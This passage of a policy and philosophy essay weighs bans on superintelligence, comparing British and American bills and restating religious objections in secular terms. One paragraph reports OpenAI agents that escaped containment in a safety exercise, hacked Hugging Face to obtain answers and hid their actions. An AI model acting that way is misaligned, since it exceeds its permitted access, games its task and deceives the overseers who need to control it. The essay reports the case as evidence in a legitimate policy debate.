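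The comparison is weakest on enforcement, because AI systems don't develop on a common timetable that inspectors could check the way they can count an embryo's days. Tarassenko described a Google DeepMind scale from level 1, roughly an unskilled person, to level 5, better than all humans. He thought AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had already reached level 5 at that one task, while general systems were still at level 1. Experts who agreed on the scale could still disagree about where a system belonged on it, for example if it was superhuman at mathematics but poor at running a household.

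Legislators could choose a threshold that is easier to measure. The American bill would pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> (ten trillion trillion) or more operations. Officials can estimate that figure from the number of chips and how long they ran. But it measures the computing used to train a system, not what the system can do, and as engineers find more efficient methods, they can get the same ability from less computing. The 14-day limit on embryo research had a similar weakness, since some critics thought the primitive streak was morally irrelevant, but the streak appeared at about the same time in every embryo.

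A ban would also burden researchers far more than the 14-day rule did, so AI companies have much more reason to resist it than embryologists had. Hunt himself said that these companies have made superintelligence their explicit goal, so a ban would forbid what they most want to build. They could still sell medical tools and other narrow systems.

Mistakes would also matter more with superintelligence than with embryo research. If a laboratory in another country kept an embryo alive for 20 days, people in Britain might be appalled but would be in no danger. A superintelligence that escaped control abroad could harm them whatever British law said. A legislature therefore has reason to set its limit well short of the danger, where there will be the least evidence that anything is wrong.

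Time is another difficulty. Britain took eight years to pass an Act after appointing Warnock's committee, and Clement-Jones said many experts expected superintelligence within five to ten. The example therefore supports starting a commission soon more than it supports any particular ban. A commission could settle which harms the law should prevent and who should judge whether a system could cause them. Without those answers, even people who agree on a moratorium would not know what it forbids.

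### The two bills

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence and helped Hunt prepare his debate, drafted a British bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describe its main provisions, which differ in several ways from those of ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

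| | ControlAI's draft for Britain | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise, displace or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
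| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Penalty for companies | A fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | A "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company |
| Rules for weaker systems | Precautions against improving four dangerous skills, such as cyberattack, and a ban on largely autonomous AI research by AI systems | A pause on advanced AI until a new federal department is staffed and has set rules |
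| When the ban ends | No end date | Never |

ControlAI's draft has no theological premise. The aims in its purpose clause are to prevent superintelligence, to monitor and restrict the steps towards it, and to make progress towards an international ban. The reason for these aims, national security, appears in the definition. The only religious words are in the standard opening formula for British Acts, which records the consent of "the Lords Spiritual and Temporal" (the Lords Spiritual are the bishops).

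Under the British definition, a system could be far more intelligent than any human and remain legal if it had no power to damage the country's security in this way. The draft has no end date, but it would stop applying to any system that lacked that power. Someone who believes that God forbids a greater mind would find this law too weak. A supporter of the self-government ban might too, because the list of protected authorities leaves out Parliament, the courts and the voters. A machine that left the government and police in charge but made elections meaningless might fall outside the definition.

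In other respects ControlAI's draft is very strict. A person can commit the main offence recklessly as well as intentionally, and intending to produce benefits is no defence. The draft also makes it a crime to "facilitate" the development of superintelligence, which a prosecutor might apply to a scientist who published a useful method. It protects free expression in its definition of harmful manipulation by AI, but does not expressly exempt scientific publication from the main offence. This gap matters because a conviction can carry a life sentence, and a reason that justifies closing a dangerous laboratory may not justify imprisoning a scientist for publishing a paper.

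Philosophers of public reason should welcome one duty in the rules on dangerous skills. Before the home secretary makes developers take precautions, she has to give Parliament a statement of the dangers she has in mind, her evidence that the precautions would help, and her grounds for thinking that they restrict no more than necessary. She has to review it at least every six months. A minister could not meet this duty by citing God's will. But it does not apply to the ban on superintelligence itself, which carries the heaviest penalties.

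The bill has little chance of becoming law because private members' bills, like Enoch Powell's embryo bill in the 1980s, rarely get enough parliamentary time.

Sanders and Casar also defend their American bill on secular grounds. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar warns of danger to Americans' security, freedom and lives, and Sanders objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The announcement mentions God only in a quotation from an AI agent, which wrote "OH MY GOD!" after it found others like itself.

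The agent was one of more than a thousand at OpenAI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how the agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. Sanders says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. An opponent of the ban can examine this evidence and dispute what follows from it. It shows that a leading company lost control of systems weaker than superintelligence, which is a good reason to stop until control improves but a much weaker reason for a permanent ban.

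The sponsors' summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, but the bill they unveiled on 23 September covered only systems that exceed them, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. Like the theological ban, the later version forbids a mind greater than the human mind, whether or not the machine is dangerous. Sanders described his aim as banning "systems that humanity cannot fully control", but the bill would apply even to a system that engineers had proved controllable.

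The sponsors could try to fill this gap with an argument about power. Sanders told reporters that AI could endanger democratic institutions, and a controllable superintelligence might make its owners more dangerous. But concentrated ownership has other remedies. In June Sanders had proposed a public wealth fund paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). To justify a permanent ban, he would have to show that no form of public ownership or oversight could keep a superintelligence under democratic control.

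Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. Trump opposed international control of AI and told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Fortune judged the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

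### Who asks for "never"

Both religious and secular opponents of superintelligence have been willing to compromise. The evangelical leaders and the Bishop of Hereford attached conditions to their objections, and Hunt, Foster and Clement-Jones asked for conditional restrictions without arguing from religion. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban and give secular reasons for it. One supporter of that ban, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said only that it would be a good change "for the foreseeable future".

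Religious leaders have asked for permanent bans on other technologies. In June 2024 Pope Francis urged the leaders of the G7 countries to ban lethal autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In the cloning debate, Father Moraczewski held that nobody may clone a person even once. People who think an act is wrong in itself have no reason to set a date for allowing it. The Bishop of Hereford did not consider superintelligence wrong in itself. He praised AI's uses in medicine and described a kind of superior machine he would not fear, so a conditional moratorium suited his beliefs.

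Others may hold beliefs that they don't state in their public appeals. People who write to a president or address a parliament usually choose reasons their audience might act on, and people who want thousands of signatures leave out anything that would put signatories off. A Christian who thinks superintelligence offends God can sign the Statement because she also fears an accident.

If engineers solved the problem of control, a Christian who supported a ban for both religious and safety reasons would have only the religious one left. Hunt would have the safe and controllable development he asked for, and Moore and Rodriguez would lose the objection in their letter. The bishop could still ask whether the machine was wise or loving. Sanders and Casar would have to explain why the country should imprison people for building a machine that humans could control. A Christian who still wanted a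 ban would have to tell her fellow citizens that God forbids the machine, or find another reason they could assess.

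## Religious arguments against superintelligence in secular terms

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Pope Leo XIV, 2026) gives religious reasons for concern about AI alongside reasons that an atheist could assess. Published in May, it is an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, addressed to all people of goodwill as well as to Catholics. It does not ask for a ban on superintelligence, but it contains the ideas that a Christian would probably use to argue for one. It therefore helps show how much of a religious objection remains without its theology.

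### Two kinds of premise in one encyclical

Pope Leo XIV organises the encyclical around two building projects in the Bible. At Babel, people who want to make a name for themselves build a tower to reach the heavens, and God scatters them. In Jerusalem, returning exiles led by Nehemiah rebuild the city walls, with each family responsible for its own section. Leo blames the failure at Babel on pride, enforced uniformity and planning "without reference to God". In his view, people have dignity because God made them in his image and loves them, so it does not depend on their abilities or success.

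Much of the rest of his argument does not depend on theology. He worries that private companies with more resources than many governments control the data, computing power and platforms that other people rely on. Power concentrated in so few hands, he writes, "tends to become opaque and evade public oversight". He wants people to be able to find out who is responsible for an AI system's decision, challenge the decision and obtain a remedy for any harm. He also defends adopting AI more slowly at times, because laws and safeguards take longer to develop than the technology.

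Leo XIV says that the Church does not claim the functions of the state and that its social teaching offers principles, not technical solutions. Applying those principles takes philosophy and the social sciences, and no single answer suits every country. But he repeats Pope Francis's view that nobody may confine religion to private life, and he thinks the Church must speak when politics fails, "not in order to dominate, but to promote communion". This fits Habermas's division between informal debate and the institutions of the state. The pope also holds that reason can discover values that apply to everyone, so he expects that unbelievers can reach some of his conclusions.

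He says technology is not evil in itself but is never neutral, because it takes on the character of the people who design, finance and use it. Yet he writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". On its own, that sentence sounds like the rationale for the theological ban.

The context suggests a narrower meaning. The sentence follows a discussion of transhumanism and a list of people, from Nelson Mandela to ordinary nurses and parents, whose lives show what in humanity is worth keeping. Cardinal Fernandez (2026), speaking at the encyclical's launch, contrasted it with forms of posthumanism that would replace humanity. Leo XIV notes that AI systems often surpass human intelligence in speed and computing capacity, and he counts the results as benefits, so he cannot object to every machine that outperforms people. A Catholic who wanted a ban could quote the sentence, but she would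 need her own argument that a mind greater than the human mind surpasses humanity in the sense he meant.

The encyclical gives her little support for that argument. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) criticises Pope Leo for ignoring artificial general intelligence and catastrophic risk, both of which the Vatican had discussed in a document of January 2025. He came closer to the subject in a speech on 30 October, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes at length in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). He told a group that included AI researchers that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" applications of AI, and that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. That is a reason for a moratorium, and it contains no theological premise. The only ban he requested was on lethal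 autonomous weapons, which governments were due to discuss in Geneva in November, according to Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026).

### Benanti on tools and masters

In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti argues that AI must remain a tool and never become a master. Before anyone develops superintelligence, he wants sufficient oversight, a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and clear public consent. These conditions are close to those in the Statement he signed. His essay does not rule out a superintelligence that meets them, as long as people do not hand over their critical decisions to it.

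Benanti combines this with a religious account of intelligence. He says that Christians regard wisdom and moral reasoning as qualities of the soul, a "divine spark" that no algorithm can have. This premise adds less to his case than one might expect, because his conditions for superintelligence depend on control and consent and would stand without it. If a machine can never have what matters most about the human mind, building it usurps nothing. A machine without a soul might also still design a weapon or manipulate an election.

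The premise does matter when he argues that AI systems should never have rights. His secular reason is that rights belong only to those capable of duties and moral reflection. Taken literally, this would deny rights to newborn babies and to the embryos whose right to life his Church defends, which he presumably does not accept. His real reason seems to be that human beings have a special status whatever their abilities, and the secular reason is a poor substitute for it.

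### Four arguments for a ban

Neither man sets out a full religious argument for banning superintelligence, but a believer could build at least four from ideas in their texts and the wider Christian tradition.

| Argument | Religious premises | Nearest secular version |
|---|---|---|
| Image of God | God made human beings in his image and gave them authority over the Earth. Nobody may hand that authority to something that does not bear his image. A superintelligence would take it over. | Human beings have equal dignity, whatever their intelligence. |
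| Babel | God has set limits on what human beings may attempt. Making a mind greater than their own goes beyond those limits. | People should take precautions against disasters they cannot undo, and nobody should hold unchecked power. |
| Idolatry | Only God deserves unconditional trust and obedience. People would give these to a superintelligence. Nobody should make an idol. | People should not depend on a machine in ways that damage their judgment or freedom. |
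| Stewardship | The Earth belongs to God, who entrusted it to human beings. A steward may not give it away or gamble with it. Building a superintelligence would do one or the other. | Living people have duties to their descendants. |

### The image of God

Equal dignity cannot support a ban, for the same reason George's argument about human worth could not. The religious version has this problem too. Leo XIV says that no failure or humiliation can diminish the value of a human life, so presumably a superintelligent machine cannot either.

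Equal dignity can support regulation of how people use superintelligence. Leo XIV objects to systems that decide who gets a job, credit or public services when nobody takes responsibility for the decision and the people turned away cannot appeal. He also condemns the idea that people must earn their worth by being efficient, which could become more tempting if a superintelligence did most work better than any human. A legislature could guarantee people the right to appeal important decisions to a human, and forbid officials to make basic rights depend on productivity, without stopping developers from building superintelligence.

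The stronger part of the religious argument concerns authority. In Genesis, God gives human beings dominion over the Earth, and the nearest secular idea is self-government, though the two only partly overlap. A human dictator who used a superintelligence to rule everyone else would destroy self-government but leave dominion in human hands. Citizens who govern themselves may delegate a task to a machine if they can take it back, while a believer may think that people have no right to delegate authority that God gave them. Self-government could therefore support a permanent ban only if the delegation were irreversible.

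Putting the argument in secular terms also removes its reason for limiting special status to human beings. A believer can say that humans have this status because God chose them, but under a secular account such as Rawls's, a machine with the right capacities could also qualify for protection.

In the October speech that Marcus quotes, the pope warned that legal personhood for AI might leave people harmed by a system confronting "a faceless entity". An atheist can share this practical worry. But a legislature could keep developers liable whatever legal status it gave their machines, so the worry supports clear liability rules and does not settle what a machine is owed.

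### Designed children and designed machines

Habermas's argument against designing children is meant to protect the one being designed, in this case the machine. If a superintelligence were a person, the argument would apply to it with more force than to a designed child. Parents might choose a few of their child's genes, but developers choose what a system learns from, what behaviour to reward and when to switch it off. This would be a reason to forbid making a superintelligence for the machine's own sake. But it would apply equally to an artificial person of ordinary intelligence, and it would not apply to a superintelligence that was not a person. Neither the pope nor Benanti could use the argument, because both regard machines as tools.

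Part of Habermas's argument about designed children may also apply to people who live with a superintelligence. Habermas thought each person must be able to see herself as the author of her own life. Leo XIV describes systems that track people's movements, purchases and relationships, and use the data to predict and influence what they do, often without their full awareness. A superintelligence might do this so well that many of a person's aims would come from its owners. Like the designed child, she could not respond to the people who had shaped her, because she would not know what they had done.

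The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a government can stop a company from manipulating people, and they may recover, but nobody can change how a designed child's life began. Children born in a world with superintelligence would also still have genes that nobody had chosen. The argument therefore supports strict laws against covert manipulation. It would support a ban on building the machine only if regulators could not reliably detect what a system much cleverer than themselves was doing. That could be true, and people of any faith can look for evidence about it.

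### Babel

In Genesis, God sees the tower of Babel and says that nothing people propose to do will now be impossible for them. Some readers conclude that the ambition itself was the offence, and the theological case for banning superintelligence depends on that reading. Leo XIV puts more weight on how and why the people built. He praises the families who built under Nehemiah for sharing the work and keeping God at its centre, and he says that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation. On his reading, the tower's height was not itself wrong, so building a superintelligence might not be wrong merely because of how intelligent it would be.

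Overconfidence is a fairly close secular counterpart to pride. Leo XIV observes that developers do not design every detail of current AI systems but create conditions in which the intelligence "grows", and that important parts of its workings remain unknown. Citizens therefore have reason to demand more than the developers' own assurances, particularly if a mistake would be irreversible. This supports a moratorium until someone meets a demanding standard of proof, but not a ban that continues after that.

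The objection to unchecked power applies even to a machine that obeys its owners. Leo XIV thinks that giving AI good values is not enough if a few people choose those values for everyone. His demands for accountability would be hard to meet if a superintelligence made public decisions for reasons nobody could follow, because citizens could not assess or properly challenge its justification.

Whether people need to understand a superintelligence's reasoning depends on what they use it for. Doctors can test a drug it proposes without knowing how it arrived at the idea, but a prisoner needs reasons for a sentence it proposes. Accountability is therefore a reason to keep such systems out of courts and ministries, and perhaps for a moratorium on building them until public institutions can supervise their owners. Justifying a permanent ban on this ground would require evidence that no institution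 could ever supervise those owners.

The secular version of the argument loses the idea that success could be worse than failure. To someone who believes that God forbids the attempt, a Tower of Babel that reached heaven would be a greater offence than one that fell down. A superintelligence that worked safely under proper supervision would completely answer the secular objection. Leo XIV lists among the signs of Babel the pretence that one language can translate everything, including "the mystery of the person". He meant the language of data, but a believer might make the same complaint about being asked to express her faith in secular terms.

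### Idolatry

The charge of idolatry is hard to apply to superintelligence. Psalm 115 mocks idols because they have mouths but cannot speak and hands but cannot feel, whereas a superintelligence would answer its worshippers and might give them excellent advice. Benanti still warns against creating "a new, lifeless authority". Leo XIV speaks of the idolatry of profit and asks people neither to demonise nor to idolise their tools.

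He says the secular danger is that easy answers can weaken people's judgment and creativity, and that machines that imitate affection may gradually take away the desire for real relationships. He adds that companies design services to hold people's attention by exploiting their weaknesses. He supports age limits and legal duties for the companies, and wants schools to teach pupils when not to use AI. Benanti would add a right to live free of AI.

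These measures are all forms of regulation. Unhealthy dependence comes from how people use a machine, and it can develop with systems far below superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would therefore come too late for some people and restrict uses that harm nobody. Adults may also object that the state should not protect them from their own habits. That objection is weaker if employers and public offices all rely on the machine, because people who wanted to avoid it could not. Benanti's proposed right would help them. If a whole society became unable to manage without the machine, the problem would again be the loss of self-government, and a ban would require evidence that the loss was likely and permanent.

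Restating the objection to idolatry as a concern about dependence loses more of the original meaning than the other translations do. Idolatry is wrong even if the idol is kind and the worshipper flourishes, whereas dependence is bad only when it harms people. Most patients, for example, are right to depend completely on their anaesthetists.

A law against making idols would also be especially hard to defend in religious terms. In the 2010s the American engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church, Way of the Future, devoted to a godhead based on AI. Its members would be entitled to the same religious freedom as Christians. A state that banned superintelligence because it was a false god would be ruling against their religion in favor of another.

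### Stewardship

Of the four translations, the secular version of stewardship best supports a moratorium. Leo XIV says that nothing is true progress if it damages the living conditions of later generations, and he quotes a Tolkien character who wants those who live after to have "clean earth to till". An unbeliever can accept this duty to later generations, and extinction would be the most complete failure to meet it. Unlike extinction, a mistaken ban is reversible, since a later parliament can repeal it.

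The same concern for descendants counts against a permanent ban, because it would take away their option to build a superintelligence. Later generations may learn how to control one and may badly need what it could discover. Supporters of a permanent ban would have to claim that no future discovery should change the decision, and it's hard to see how anyone alive now could know that.

The parable of the talents is awkward even for the religious version of the argument. In it, a master entrusts money to three servants, then praises the two who trade with it and condemns the one who buried his share out of fear. Leo XIV applies the parable to scientific discoveries, which he calls talents entrusted to humanity "so that they may bear fruit". A Christian developer could argue that a permanent ban would bury the talent. Her opponent could reply that a steward may invest the owner's money but not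 stake the whole estate, which supports waiting until the risk is smaller.

A secular version of the stewardship argument has no owner for the steward to answer to. This makes little difference if a superintelligence kills people, since the victims are wronged whoever owns the Earth. It matters if humanity dies out peacefully because people stop having children and leave the world to machines. There would be no descendants to wrong, and some transhumanists would call the machines our descendants. A secular opponent can still appeal to the interests of people already living, or to Rawls's idea of a society that continues indefinitely. A believer can say more simply that humans gave away an Earth that God had entrusted to them.

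### A gift without a giver

Michael Sandel tried to keep part of the religious attitude to creation without its theology. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he argued that parents who genetically enhance their children fail to appreciate life as a gift. They want too much control and lose what the theologian William F. May called an "openness to the unbidden". Sandel thought this idea could stand without God. People call a musician's talent a gift without asking who gave it, meaning only that it is not wholly her own doing.

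He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and that meaning has moral consequences. Sandel thought that people who see their talents as good luck have reason to be humble about their success and to share its rewards with people who were less lucky. He feared that if parents could choose all their children's talents, successful people would see themselves as self-made and feel less obligation to others.

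Sandel's idea that life is a gift is harder to turn into a prohibition if there is no giver, because there is then nobody to whom people could owe gratitude or whose wishes they could have to respect. The philosopher Frances Kamm objected that cancer cells and tornadoes are also products of nature, and nobody thinks that people should honour them. Sandel allowed medicine because it restores natural human capacities. But his distinction between healing and enhancement depends on a judgment about which parts of nature are worth preserving, and citizens disagree about that as they do about God.

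The idea fits superintelligence even less well than it fits enhancement. Building a machine still leaves children's genes to chance. Sandel also objected that parents who enhance their children have too much control over them, whereas the usual fear about superintelligence is that its makers would have too little control over it. He could still criticise the ambition to master nature that leads people to build it, but ambition is a poor basis for a criminal offence, since one scientist in a laboratory might want mastery while another wants to cure her son.

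The point about sharing is more useful. AI companies built their systems with data that, as Leo XIV notes, comes from many contributors, and he argues that a select few should not own it all. If the companies' success is partly a gift in Sandel's sense, citizens have a reason to tax the profits or claim a share in them. This argument supports regulating ownership rather than a ban, because it assumes that superintelligence has already been built.

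### Whether translation is a pretext

An opponent could object that the believer's secular reasons are all a pretext, because she decided to support a ban on superintelligence before she looked for them and judged each one by whether it led to the ban. The opponent could add that no discovery would change her mind. If engineers solve the problem of control, she will argue that superintelligence concentrates power, and if parliament solves that, she will argue that it makes people dependent on it.

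Her defenders can reply that a law's justification does not depend on the sincerity of those who argue for it, an objection that also counts against Audi's principle of secular motivation. It is also legitimate to look for arguments after reaching a conclusion. Lawyers and mathematicians often do so, and a proof is no worse because someone believed the theorem first. Executives who want to build superintelligence may have found their arguments about curing disease in the same way.

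This answer is right about the law but does not excuse the legislator. If she offers reasons she thinks are bad, she misleads her fellow citizens and fails Rawls's requirement of sincerity, even if the law is justified. She can avoid this by being open about her reasons. The encyclical gives both religious and secular reasons, and readers can tell which ones depend on faith. A Catholic who agrees with George may also hold that God forbids an act because it harms people, in which case the secular reason is part of the religious one.

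Other people still have reason to check her work, because she was looking for a particular answer. Someone who searches only for arguments in favour of a ban will find them and may miss better arguments against it. Citizens treat research paid for by a drug company with similar caution. They do not assume it is false, but they want someone else to repeat it.

They can also compare the stated reason with the law, which is easier than guessing at motives. If a legislator cites the risk of losing control but proposes a permanent ban, her reason doesn't justify the whole ban. She may be hiding a religious purpose, or she may have drafted the bill badly. Either way, Parliament can narrow the ban to what the reason supports. A believer who had offered the reason as a pretext would then have helped to pass a safety moratorium, which would lapse on the same day whatever her motives.
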